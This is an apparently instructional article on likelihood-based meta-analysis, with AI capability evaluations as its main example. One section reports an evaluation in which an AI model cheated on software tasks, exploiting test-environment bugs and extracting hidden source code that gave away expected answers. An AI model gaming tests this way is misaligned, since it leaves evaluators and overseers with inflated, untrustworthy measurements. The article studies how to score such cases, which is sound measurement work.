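# Combining likelihood results from separate studies run under different protocols

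## Likelihoods, nuisance parameters and protocols

Meta-analysis statistically combines results from separate studies of one question. Medical researchers use it to combine clinical trials, and particle physicists do something similar with measurements from different detectors. The simplest form takes an estimate and a standard error from each study and averages the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This works well for large studies that followed the same procedure. It works less well when a study recorded two events in forty, when one trial gave twice the dose of another, or when one tester let an AI system work twenty times as long as another tester did.

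A likelihood function preserves more of what a study observed than an estimate and a standard error do. *VERaiPHY* (Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026), the opening article of a series on statistical standards for physicists, therefore advises combining analyses at the level of the likelihood, which preserves asymmetric uncertainties and sources of error that several studies share. The same mathematics applies to AI evaluations, but the assumptions need more care because two evaluations of one AI model may have less in common than two detectors that measure the mass of the same particle.

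### Protocols

A study's *protocol* is everything about how investigators ran it that can change the result. In tests of AI systems, two parts of the protocol cause most of the difficulty in combining results. The *budget* is the limit on the tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), turns, time or money that the system may use in one attempt. The *harness*, which many sources call a scaffold, is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. The protocol also includes the task set, the number of attempts at each task and the scoring rule.

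A success rate is therefore a property of a model under a protocol. The same holds for the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. A 50% horizon of two hours means the system succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, given the test's budget and harness.

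In clinical research, dose and length of follow-up correspond to the budget, the way clinicians deliver a treatment to the harness, and the patients to the task set. Reid's *On Partial Likelihood* discusses a trial of two treatments for septic shock in which 74 of 212 patients died within 28 days on the new treatment and 92 of 212 on the old. Had the investigators followed the same patients for 90 days, both counts would have been at least as high, much as a larger budget gives an AI system more time to finish. The parallel is looser for dose, because a higher dose can make outcomes worse.

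### Three evaluators

Consider an invented example, whose numbers come from no real evaluation. Three evaluators test the same AI model on cyber tasks of similar difficulty.

| Evaluator (invented) | Budget per run | Harness | Successes | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5M tokens | 1 | 2 of 40 | 5% | −2.94 |
| B | 10M tokens | 1 | 8 of 40 | 20% | −1.39 |
| C | 50M tokens | 2 | 12 of 40 | 30% | −0.85 |

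Each run is a separate task, attempted once. Forty attempts at a single task would mostly be evidence about that task.

The *target quantity* is the number that the combination should estimate, together with the conditions under which it holds. Here it is the model's success rate with 50M tokens and harness 1. None of the evaluators measured it. A and B used harness 1 with smaller budgets, and C used 50M tokens with a different harness. A and B differ only in budget, so comparing them tests the effect of budget. B and C differ in both budget and harness, so the rise from 20% to 30% could come from the extra tokens, the new harness, or a combination of the two, possibly with one of them lowering the success rate.

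The last column gives the *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds. Statisticians usually model success probabilities on this scale because it has no upper or lower limit. Adding 15 percentage points to a rate of 90% gives an impossible 105%, but log-odds still convert to a probability between 0 and 1 after any amount is added. The difference between two log-odds is the logarithm of an odds ratio, a measure many clinical trials use to report the effect of a treatment.

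### From a count to a likelihood

Take evaluator B. If every run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the binomial formula gives the probability of exactly 8 successes in 40 runs:

C(40, 8) · p⁸ · (1 − p)³²

The first factor is the number of ways to choose which 8 of the 40 runs succeed. Before the test, we would fix p and use a formula of this kind to calculate the probability of each possible count. After the test, the count is known, so we hold the 8 fixed and vary p. Used this way, the formula is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown parameter. For B, it equals 0.026 at p = 10%, 0.156 at p = 20% and 0.056 at p = 30%. The observed count is thus about 2.8 times as probable if the true rate is 20% as if it is 30%.

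This does not mean that 20% is 2.8 times as probable as 30%. Cousins (2020) explains in *What is the likelihood function* that a likelihood is not a probability distribution for the parameter, and that the area under its curve has no meaning. The statistician Ronald Fisher chose the separate word in the 1920s to mark the difference. Getting probabilities for p also requires a prior distribution, as in Bayesian inference. Cousins adds that a likelihood is only as valid as the probability model behind it, which matters more as the models get more elaborate.

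In practice one works with the natural logarithm. For B the *log-likelihood* is

8 ln p + 32 ln(1 − p)

plus a constant that one can drop, because only differences in height matter. It peaks at p = 8/40, the maximum likelihood estimate.

The curve also gives an interval. *Maximum Likelihood, Profile Likelihood, and Penalized Likelihood* (Cole, Chu and Greenland, 2014), a primer for epidemiologists, gives the usual rule, which is to keep every parameter value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. This number is half of 3.84, the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. By Wilks's theorem, twice the drop in log-likelihood from the peak to the true value approximately follows that distribution in large samples, so the interval contains the true value in about 95% of repetitions. The likelihood at each end of the interval is about a seventh of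 its peak. For the invented data, the intervals are 0.8% to 14.7% for A, 9.7% to 34.0% for B and 17.3% to 45.1% for C.

The Wald interval is simpler than the likelihood-ratio interval and, according to the statistician's half of the *PHYSTAT Informal Review* (2024), is the most common choice. For 95% confidence, it is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For evaluator A, this gives −1.8% to 11.8%, which includes impossible negative success rates. Calculating the interval in log-odds and converting back gives 1.3% to 17.9%, so the Wald interval depends on the scale. The likelihood-ratio interval is the same on either scale and always stays between 0 and 1.

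The likelihood-ratio interval is still an approximation, and it is least accurate when counts are small. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (Cousins, 2018) compares methods for a count of 3 from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. The likelihood-ratio interval at 68% confidence is 1.58 to 5.08, while a method that guarantees its stated confidence level gives 1.37 to 5.92. Evaluator A's count of two successes is similarly small, so its upper limit of 14.7% is probably somewhat too low.

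### Nuisance parameters

Each evaluator's count, taken alone, involves one unknown, but most real models have more. A *nuisance parameter* is an unknown that the model needs but that is not the target quantity. Which unknowns are nuisance parameters depends on the question. Physicists who measure how strongly the Higgs boson interacts with other particles treat its mass as a nuisance parameter, and those who measure its mass treat the interaction strengths as nuisance parameters.

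Cole and colleagues work through an example with 30 infants who carried cholera bacteria. The question was whether low levels of antibiotics in their mothers' milk raised the infants' risk of diarrhoea over ten days. Of the 14 infants in the low-antibiotic group, 12 fell ill, compared with 7 of the 16 in the high-antibiotic group. The target quantity is the odds ratio between the groups, but the model also needs the baseline risk in the high-antibiotic group, which is unknown and not of interest in itself.

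The *profile likelihood* at each odds ratio is the likelihood at the baseline risk that makes the data most probable given that odds ratio. In general, for a target quantity θ and nuisance parameters ν, it is the maximum of L(θ, ν) over ν at each θ. At an odds ratio of 1, both groups must have the same risk, and the best-fitting common risk is 19/30, or 63%. The log-likelihood there is 3.0 below its overall maximum, more than the cutoff of 1.92, so the interval excludes an odds ratio of 1. Cole and colleagues report an estimate of 7.71 and an interval from 1.47 to 61.1, which is wide because the data come from only thirty infants.

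Estimating the baseline once, at 7/16, and treating it as known increases the drop at an odds ratio of 1 from 3.0 to 5.3, which makes the evidence look far stronger than it is. O'Rourke (2011), in *Drawing Inference*, a paper on displaying how separate pieces of evidence contribute to a result, warns that this shortcut can badly mislead. The Bayesian remedy is to average over the nuisance parameter with a prior distribution.

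Reid notes that when there are many nuisance parameters, the profile likelihood is too concentrated around its peak because it ignores the errors in estimating them. The standard example is the variance in a regression. With 40 observations and 10 coefficients, maximum likelihood divides the sum of squared residuals by 40, while the preferred estimate divides by 30. In matched-pair data where each pair has its own baseline, the profile estimate of the odds ratio does not converge to the true value as the number of pairs grows. The problem shrinks quickly once there are more than a few observations per nuisance parameter, so it should be a greater concern when combining many tiny studies, each with its own nuisance parameters, than when combining three studies of forty runs.

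In the invented example, connecting the counts to the question requires nuisance parameters. The log-odds of C's success rate can be written as the target log-odds plus the effect of using harness 2. C's result of 12 in 40 provides information about the sum of these two terms, but not about how it divides between them. A and B similarly need a term for their smaller budgets.

### Why log-likelihoods add

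When two studies are independent, the probability of seeing both sets of data is the product of the separate probabilities. A likelihood is a probability of data, so the likelihoods multiply and the log-likelihoods add. Independence means that, for given parameter values, the result of one study carries no information about the result of the other. If two evaluators drew the same forty tasks, their results would not be independent, because a task that happened to be easy would raise both counts.

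The benefit of adding the studies' log-likelihoods depends on which parameters the studies have in common. O'Rourke distinguishes parameters that are common to all studies, parameters that differ arbitrarily, and parameters that differ but come from a common distribution. Each study adds evidence about a common parameter, so the combined curve gets narrower. A parameter that differs arbitrarily adds another unknown for each study. For example, two trials of the same treatment that share an odds ratio but have separate baseline risks give a combined likelihood with three parameters, and only the odds ratio benefits from combining them.

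Log-likelihoods can be added even when the studies don't share the parameter they are assumed to share. If we assumed that all three evaluators had measured the same success rate, the sum of their log-likelihoods would be 22 ln p + 98 ln(1 − p), with a peak at 18.3% and an interval from 12.1% to 25.9%, much narrower than B's or C's. But A's own interval ends at 14.7%, below that peak, and 18.3% is not the success rate under any protocol that anyone used or asked about. O'Rourke advises plotting each study's curve beside the total, which makes such disagreement easy to see.

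### Two routes to a combined result

Analysts can combine the studies in two ways, which differ in when they remove the nuisance parameters. In *pooling of profiles*, they profile each study separately to get one curve per study for the target quantity, then add the logarithms of the curves. In a *joint model*, they write one likelihood for all the data, with some parameters shared and others specific to a single study, then profile that likelihood. Grosso and colleagues write the joint likelihood as a product over studies of terms L(θ, ν_own, ν_shared), and the hard part is deciding which nuisance parameters are shared. The physicists who combined the Higgs measurements of ATLAS and CMS, two detectors at CERN, had to decide this for each parameter in two large models. Pooling is much less demanding because it needs only a published curve from each study. The two methods give the same curve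 when the target quantity is the only parameter the studies share. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* is therefore too strict, as a general rule, when it calls the pooling of two experiments' profiles "unreliable" and tells readers to profile after combining. The three evaluators do not meet that condition if one budget effect governs both A and B, since profiling them separately would allow the effect to take different values in A's data and B's.

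## Choosing the target quantity and deciding which studies measure it

Before combining any results, the analyst has to write down what the combined number will measure. The invented example has a precise target, the model's success rate with 50M tokens and harness 1. A looser target such as "the model's cyber ability" would be a problem because all three evaluators could claim to have measured it, even though their rates range from 5% to 30%.

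### Ability, ceilings and task populations

A model's ability is a different quantity from its performance with a particular harness. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference about ability, not a direct measurement of it. In one version of their model, the score on question i is

θᵢ + s(wording) + r(settings) + g(context) + noise

Here θᵢ is the underlying ability on that question. The next three terms are systematic shifts caused by the phrasing of the question, settings such as the randomness of the model's sampling, and surroundings such as the system prompt. Repeating the run averages out the noise but not the shifts, so a study that uses one harness throughout measures the sum of θᵢ and the shifts. Separating θᵢ from the shifts takes a further assumption. For wording, Jo and Wilson assume that the shifts average zero over all the natural ways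 to phrase a question. It is hard to think of a similar assumption for harnesses, because engineers build them to raise scores. A combination should therefore usually estimate performance with a named harness.

One reasonable alternative target is the best performance that anyone could get from the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, recommends that scoring always stay the same across the results being compared. It is less strict about prompts and settings. Evaluators may need to adapt these to the model if they want to learn what it can do, since a poorly suited prompt gives little information about its capability. But if the target is the best possible performance, each evaluator's rate is only a lower bound, apart from sampling error. Averaging these bounds makes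 no sense, because the average is below the highest rate already achieved.

The same problem arises with budgets. C's 30% is the success rate at 50M tokens, while the *ceiling* is the value that rate would approach if the budget kept growing. No finite run measures the ceiling directly, so an analyst who targets it must also choose a model of how success rises with budget. For a question about misuse, the success rate at a budget an attacker could afford is often more useful.

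The target quantity must also specify which tasks it covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, the success rate on the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, the rate on the wider population of similar questions. If rerunning evaluator B's forty tasks always produced the same eight successes, the rate on those tasks would be exactly 20%, but the interval from 9.7% to 34.0% would still apply to the population from which B drew them. NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population.

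Either choice is legitimate. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing business AI systems, targets the performance of one fully specified system on a fixed bank of tasks. It uses its interval to assess separately whether the ranking of systems would hold on a similar bank. When evaluators use different task sets, a combined analysis can rarely use the fixed-bank target because there is no single bank.

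A wider population also needs weights. If a model solves 40% of web tasks and 10% of cryptography tasks, its expected rate is 32.5% on a test with thirty web and ten cryptography tasks, but 17.5% on a test with the numbers reversed. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) handles this by dividing the evaluation conditions into groups in advance and taking the group weights from outside the data. With the weights fixed, both tests provide usable evidence about each category, and the analyst can calculate the rate for the stated mixture.

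### Treatments assigned and treatments taken

Clinical trials have a similar ambiguity because patients do not always take their assigned treatment. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points in anyone who takes it, and nobody in the control group gets it. The groups will differ by about 9 points if 90% of the assigned patients take the drug, and by about 5 points if half of them do. Both trials correctly estimate the effect of being *assigned* the drug under their own conditions, but underestimate the effect of *taking* it. Dividing each difference by the share of assigned patients who took the drug recovers the 10 points, provided that assignment has no effect on patients who don't take it.

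Trials of AI assistance usually estimate the first of these effects. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines these trials as ones that randomly give people access to AI and estimate the effect of that access. Participants with access may hardly use the AI.

Analysts must also choose between relative and absolute effects. In the septic shock trial from Reid's paper, 34.9% of patients died on the new treatment and 43.4% on the old, an absolute difference of 8.5 percentage points and an odds ratio of 0.70. In a hospital where 10% of patients die on the old treatment, the same odds ratio would reduce deaths to 7.2%, a difference of 2.8 points. Two trials with different baseline risks can therefore have the same odds ratio but different absolute differences, or the reverse. An analyst who wants an absolute effect can combine the odds ratios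 and apply the result to a stated baseline risk, which assumes that the odds ratio holds at that baseline.

### How scoring changes the quantity

Two analysts can also get different quantities from the same runs. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

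METR's standard method counts attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated as failures, and it gave a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted those attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. Discarding them gave about 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and left no data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* compares them with the result of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore comes out slightly below that model or far above it, depending on how cheating is treated.

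The three estimates measure different quantities. Marking cheating as failure measures how often the model solves a task by permitted means when a shortcut is available. Counting it as success measures how often the model gets a passing score by any means, which could matter to someone worried about a system that evades controls. Discarding the cheating attempts measures the success rate among the remaining runs, which are probably not typical if the model cheats mostly on tasks it cannot otherwise solve. Many readers want a fourth quantity, how often the model would succeed if cheating were impossible. Measuring it requires closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks.

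Suppose the model had cheated in four of Evaluator C's twelve successful runs. C's rate is 30% if those runs count as successes, 22% (8 of 36) if C discards them, and 20% if they count as failures. The last figure equals B's rate, so C's whole apparent advantage would come from scoring, and a combination could easily misattribute it to C's larger budget and different harness.

A scoring formula can cause a similar problem without any cheating. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model decides whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A program that answers "unsafe" every time scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, although all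 five can tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. The same program scores 0.5, the level of guessing, on balanced accuracy, which gives the safe and unsafe groups equal weight.

Wang and colleagues also found that three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B scored best at avoiding harmful tasks and worst at recognising harmless records as harmless. The benchmarks test different behaviours, so this disagreement is not a defect. But it does mean that "agent safety" is only a shared label, and that the benchmarks have no common quantity for a combined likelihood to estimate.

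### A compatibility table

Once the target is written down, the analyst can compare each study's protocol with it. The table below has a row for each feature that needs an entry. Many of its details come from the settings that the International Network asks evaluators to document. The Network's guidance mainly concerns simpler automated tests, though it considers many of the practices applicable to agents too. A *bridging run* repeats one study's conditions inside another.

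| Feature | What to record for each study | Analysts can model a difference if | The study drops out if |
|---|---|---|---|
| System version | Model version, provider, reasoning effort, safeguards on or off | A bridging run links the two versions | Nobody can establish which system ran |
| Budget | Limit per attempt, and how many runs reached it | A curve relating success to budget is plausible for both studies | The limit is unknown |
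| Harness | Tools, memory, instructions, code version | A bridging run or a set of common tasks links the harnesses | Software faults caused many of the failures |
| Attempts | Attempts per task, and the rule for combining them | The result of every attempt is available | Only a best-of-several score survives, and the target is a single attempt |
| Feedback | What the system learns about its success while it can still try again | Some runs exist with and without the feedback | The feedback gives away the answer |
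| Tasks | Task list, categories, difficulty, possible exposure in training | Some tasks overlap, or a common difficulty scale exists | The tasks test a different skill, or the system had seen the answers |
| Scoring | Success criterion, judge, partial credit, treatment of cheating | Saved transcripts allow rescoring under one rule | The rules differ and no transcripts survive |
| Exclusions | Number of runs removed, and why | The analyst can restore the runs or bound their effect | The removals depended on the results, and no counts survive |

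A study that drops out at this step contributes no curve for this target. The analyst can still report it beside the combined result, and it may be good evidence for another target.

The row for system version needs more than the model's name from a results page. According to the International Network, providers can serve the same underlying model with different context lengths or numerically compressed weights, and the capabilities can differ materially. *IBIB* therefore regards a system as identified only when all eight of the components it lists are fixed.

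Raw data matter because converting a single-attempt success rate into a five-attempt rate, or back again, requires knowing how success varies between tasks. If each attempt at every task succeeds independently with probability 20%, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the model instead always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others, its single-attempt and five-attempt rates are both 20%. Feedback complicates the conversion further, because a system that learns its first answer was wrong can try something else, so its attempts are no longer independent.

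When a study excludes invalid outputs, sometimes we can only put bounds on its score. On one benchmark that Wang and colleagues examined, the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models. They therefore recalculated the scores twice, counting every invalid output first as safe and then as a successful attack. For the model with 38.7% valid outputs, the two scores are 61 percentage points apart, and a score based only on the valid outputs doesn't show that uncertainty.

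Analysts can model the differences in budget and harness between A, B and C, but modeling the harness difference requires a bridging run that nobody has done yet. This also assumes that the other rows match, which analysts would have to check.

### Overlap between studies

Two studies may be compatible in every row and still not provide two studies' worth of evidence, most plainly when both report the same runs. If a second organisation republishes B's forty runs in its own report and an analyst counts them twice, 8 of 40 becomes 16 of 80, and the interval narrows from 9.7%–34.0% to 12.3%–29.6% with no new observations.

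Shared tasks are harder to notice because the runs themselves are new. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are 16 hours or longer. Two teams that used this suite to measure long time horizons would both depend heavily on those five tasks, so a flaw in one task would affect both results in the same direction.

A shared judge has a similar effect. If two evaluators use the same language model to grade answers and it accepts some wrong ones, both success rates will be too high, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Studies of time horizons can also share estimates of how long each task takes a skilled person. If these estimates are all 30% too long, every horizon calculated from them will be 30% too long as well, however many systems or runs the studies add. A joint model can represent such an error with a shared parameter, but only if the analyst knows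 that the studies share its source. The table therefore needs to list, for every pair of studies, any tasks, runs, judges and human times that both used.

### Selective reporting

Evaluators often try several prompts or harnesses before settling on one. Suppose five harnesses all have a true success rate of 20%, and an evaluator tries each on forty fresh tasks. The best of the five will average about 11 successes, or 27.5%. If the evaluator reports only that result, its binomial likelihood will tend to peak above the true rate. Tuning on one set of tasks and measuring on another avoids this bias. The International Network calls tuning and measuring on the same tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's capabilities, and it also asks evaluators to record the settings they discarded.

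Selection can also happen between studies, when the result influences whether anyone publishes it, and the likelihood then has to change. If an evaluator publishes only when a model succeeds at least 8 times in 40, the right likelihood is the probability of the count given publication, which is the binomial probability of the count divided by the probability of at least 8 successes. A count of exactly 8 would ordinarily be about six times as probable at a true rate of 20% as at 10%. Given publication, it is 2.3 times as probable at 10% as at 20%, because a model with a true rate of 10% rarely reaches 8 successes, and when it does, the count is usually exactly 8.

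Analysts rarely know the publication rule, and sometimes the evaluator does not control it. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve the published post. METR states that the review did not change its conclusions, but also that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. A collection of published evaluations might therefore be incomplete, though this is no evidence that anyone suppressed a result. The safest protection is to list evaluations publicly before their results are known.

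### A review that declined to pool

Earlier work had found that between 0% and 60% of people in criminal-justice and forensic settings were autistic. In *Autism in Criminal-Justice and Forensic Settings*, Rusu and Delcea (2026) selected 37 numerical results from 30 reports, more than enough for a large meta-analysis, but chose to pool only six of them, in three pairs. They presented the other 31 individually.

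Rusu and Delcea kept the studies' figures separate mainly because the studies had no common population. Prison registers in Norway and Denmark recorded autism in 0.62% of prisoners, while one specialist service for offenders with intellectual disabilities recorded it in 42 of 138 patients, or 30%. Adding the Norwegian prisoners to those patients gives 0.70%, which describes neither group. The method of diagnosis also differed, since a register contains only cases that were already recognised, whereas a specialist service may look for them. Rusu and Delcea even kept the Norwegian and Danish prison figures apart, although they agreed, because they covered different years.

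They did not pool the studies that began with autistic people and counted later arrests or convictions. The outcomes and follow-up periods differed, several Swedish studies might have included the same people, and the reports used risk ratios, odds ratios and hazard ratios, which are not interchangeable. The choice of adjustment could even reverse a finding. In one study, the risk ratio for a violent conviction was 1.39 after adjustment for demographic and family factors, and 0.85 after further adjustment for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and conduct disorder. Because the two ratios are adjusted for different variables, their average would have no clear meaning.

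The two studies in each of the three pairs that passed did not always agree closely. The two services for offenders with intellectual disabilities had rates of 30% and 17%. Their pooled estimate was 23.6%, with a profile-likelihood interval from 10.7% to 42.7%, but a method that allows more for having only two studies gave an interval from 0.3% to 97.3%. Matching protocols on paper evidently does not guarantee that the true values are equal.

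Rusu and Delcea's refusal to pool more widely is convincing on its merits, but they had not registered a protocol, and they adopted the stricter rules after examining the evidence. Although they disclose this and document the changes, a reader cannot rule out that knowing the results influenced which studies seemed compatible. Evaluators can avoid that doubt by filling in the compatibility table and deciding on exclusions before they see any success rates.

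## Getting a likelihood curve from each study

Studies with compatible protocols can still be awkward to combine because they publish such different things. One evaluator releases the outcome of every run, another a pair of counts, and others only an estimate with an interval or a single score. Cunen and Hjort (2020), in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, propose a scheme for such mixed material. They call it II-CC-FF, after its three steps:

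- *Independent inspection* (II): analyse each study by itself, with a model that suits its data, and summarise the evidence about its parameter as a confidence curve. For each parameter value, this curve gives the confidence level of the interval that has that value as an endpoint.
- *Confidence conversion* (CC): turn each confidence curve into a log-likelihood.
- *Focused fusion* (FF): add the log-likelihoods and profile out everything except the target quantity. If the true values differ between studies, each study's term becomes an integral over their common distribution.

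An analyst who has a study's raw data can calculate its profile log-likelihood directly. Getting the curve takes much more work when only a summary is available.

Cunen and Hjort demonstrate the scheme on eleven randomised trials of oxytocic drugs, which doctors give during labour to reduce blood loss after the birth. Six trials reported the mean and standard deviation of the blood loss in each group. The other five reported only how many women lost more than 500 ml. If blood loss follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the drug shifts its mean by δ, the first six trials each give a log-likelihood in δ and σ. The other five provide information only about the ratio δ/σ, because a large shift in widely spread values can produce the same counts as a small shift in tightly grouped ones. Adding all eleven log-likelihoods and profiling out σ gives an estimated reduction of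 83.7 ml, with a 95% interval from 73.1 to 94.4 ml.

The order of these operations matters because, if the analysts had first reduced each of the five trials to a curve for δ alone, that curve would have been flat on each side of zero, with information only about the direction of the effect. It is therefore sometimes right to take a log-likelihood in two parameters from a study.

### Run-level data and repeated attempts

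A file with the outcome of every run is the most useful thing a study can release. With it, the analyst can write the likelihood directly, reweight the task categories and leave out tasks that another study also used. The usual mistake is to treat several attempts at one task as attempts at different tasks.

Suppose an evaluator tries ten tasks five times each and records 10 successes. Treating these as 50 independent trials gives a success rate of 20% and an interval from 10.6% to 32.4%. But if the model solved two of the tasks every time and the other eight never, the repeats added nothing to what we know about the wider population of tasks. The evidence is then 2 successes in 10 tasks, with an interval from 3.6% to 49.9%.

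The *beta-binomial* model covers this case and the less extreme ones. It gives each task its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1) with mean μ. Attempts at the same task are independent once we fix that task's probability. The chance of y successes in m attempts at a task is

P(y) = C(m, y) · B(a + y, b + m − y) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function, a = μ(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/ρ. The parameter ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same task. At ρ = 0 the formula reduces to the binomial, and as ρ approaches 1 all attempts at a task have the same outcome. The study's log-likelihood is the sum of ln P(y) over its tasks, with μ as the target quantity and ρ as a nuisance parameter.

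In the example with two tasks always solved, the best-fitting ρ is 1 at every μ, and the profile log-likelihood is exactly 2 ln μ + 8 ln(1 − μ), the same as the curve for ten single attempts. If the model had instead solved each of the ten tasks once in five attempts, the best-fitting ρ would be 0 and the interval would again be 10.6% to 32.4%. With only one attempt per task, as in the tests by evaluators A, B and C, the formula does not depend on ρ.

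A quicker correction is to divide the number of runs by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the success rate. The result is the effective number of independent runs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 language models 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. Across the 14 models with consistent settings, the median ρ was 0.744, which gives a design effect of about 4. At that correlation, 50 runs (ten tasks with five runs each) are equivalent to about 12.6 independent runs.

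The binomial interval from all 495 runs under one prompt was about half as wide as it should have been for the success rate on new problems. For the success rate on the 99 problems tested, it was about twice as wide as necessary, because differences between problems don't add error to that rate. With the intervals for new problems corrected, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable. The estimate ρ = 0.744 comes from single-turn programming with fairly low sampling randomness. Agents that use tools over many turns may well be less consistent, so each study should estimate its own ρ.

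Repeated grading creates the same problem. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven language models judge whether answers matched a reference, ten times per answer. On a test set with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation ρ between repeated judgments ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. More judgments would hardly help, since the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. When a statistical model treated the judgments as independent, its 95% intervals for the judges' false acceptance rate missed the value calculated from human labels in all 42 settings. A beta-binomial version raised coverage to 90% on the balanced test set, still slightly below the intended 95%.

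### Counts, including zero

If a study attempted each task once, the number of successes and the number of tasks are enough to compute the binomial log-likelihood. An analyst who has only these counts doesn't know which tasks they cover, and so can't reweight categories or find overlaps with other studies.

If the study repeated its tasks, an analyst needs the number of tasks that the model solved zero times, once, twice and so on up to five to compute the beta-binomial likelihood, not just a total such as 10 successes in 50 runs. Without those six numbers, the analyst can take a plausible range for ρ from similar studies and divide the binomial log-likelihood by the design effect. At ρ = 1, this turns 10 ln p + 40 ln(1 − p) into 2 ln p + 8 ln(1 − p), which matches the full calculation for the two tasks always solved. At intermediate correlations, the result is only an approximation.

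Counts are most useful when there are very few successes. Suppose an evaluator records none in forty single attempts. The log-likelihood is

40 ln(1 − p)

This curve is highest at p = 0, where it equals zero, and it falls to −0.40 at a rate of 1%, −2.05 at 5% and −4.21 at 10%. It provides evidence against high rates and supports an upper limit. But it has no interior peak, so the normal approximation, which takes its centre from the peak and its width from the curvature there, can't be used. The usual formula for the standard error of a success rate gives zero, which would give this study infinite weight in an average. On the log-odds scale, the curve keeps rising as the log-odds go to minus infinity, so it gives neither an estimate nor a standard error.

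A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure. This gives log-odds of −4.39, equivalent to a rate of 1.2%, with a standard error of 1.42. The resulting normal curve misstates the evidence against both low and high rates. At a rate of 0.01%, it is 5.7 below its peak, which would be strong evidence against that rate, even though a model with that rate would almost always fail all forty times. At 10%, it is only 1.2 below its peak, which understates the evidence against high rates.

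Leaving out the study with 0 successes in 40 is no better. If it has the same success rate as evaluator A's study, which found 2 successes in 40, the combined evidence is 2 in 80 and the estimate is 2.5%. Without it, the estimate is 5%. An analyst who routinely drops studies with no successes will tend to overestimate low success rates.

### An estimate with an interval

Many publications give only an estimate and a 95% interval. As *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) points out for measurements with unequal errors, we know just three points of the likelihood curve. If the interval is a likelihood-ratio interval, the log-likelihood at each end is 1.92 below its peak.

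Cunen and Hjort's conversion formula extends this to any confidence level. If cc(ψ) is the confidence curve at parameter value ψ, the log-likelihood is approximately

ℓ(ψ) = −½ Γ₁⁻¹(cc(ψ))

where Γ₁⁻¹ gives the percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The ends of a 50% interval are 0.23 below the peak, those of an 80% interval 0.82 and those of a 99% interval 3.32. A study that publishes intervals at these three levels as well as 95% therefore provides nine points of its curve, including the peak, at almost no cost.

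With only three points, the analyst has to assume a shape. A normal curve is symmetric, so it cannot pass through both ends of a lopsided interval. *Asymmetric Errors* (2024), which describes software for this problem, includes a "linear variance" form, in which the variance of the normal curve changes in proportion to the distance from the estimate. For an estimate p̂ whose 95% interval extends d₊ above it and d₋ below it, this gives

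ℓ(p) = −1.92 (p − p̂)² / [d₊d₋ + (d₊ − d₋)(p − p̂)]

Evaluator B's interval extends 14.0 points above the estimate of 20% and 10.3 points below it. We know B's counts, so we can check the approximation. At a rate of 30%, the approximate log-likelihood is −1.06 and the exact value is −1.03. At 5%, the approximation gives −4.9 and the exact value is −5.6, while a symmetric normal curve with the same total width gives only −2.9. The approximation gets worse farther from the estimate, and that part of the curve may matter when the combined studies disagree. No single shape is always best. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* compares two plausible ones and finds that one works better for Poisson counts and the other for the logarithms of symmetric results.

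The analyst also needs to know how the study calculated its interval. Cunen and Hjort warn that different experimental designs can have the same likelihood but different confidence curves. Suppose one evaluator plans forty runs and sees eight successes, and another plans to stop at the eighth success and reaches it on the fortieth run. Both have the likelihood p⁸(1 − p)³², but exact methods give them different intervals, so converting those intervals produces two different curves from the same evidence. A Bayesian interval also depends on a prior, and adding curves reconstructed from several Bayesian intervals counts the prior several times. If the study ignored clustering among repeated runs, the reconstructed curve will be too narrow, and the analyst can't tell this from the interval alone.

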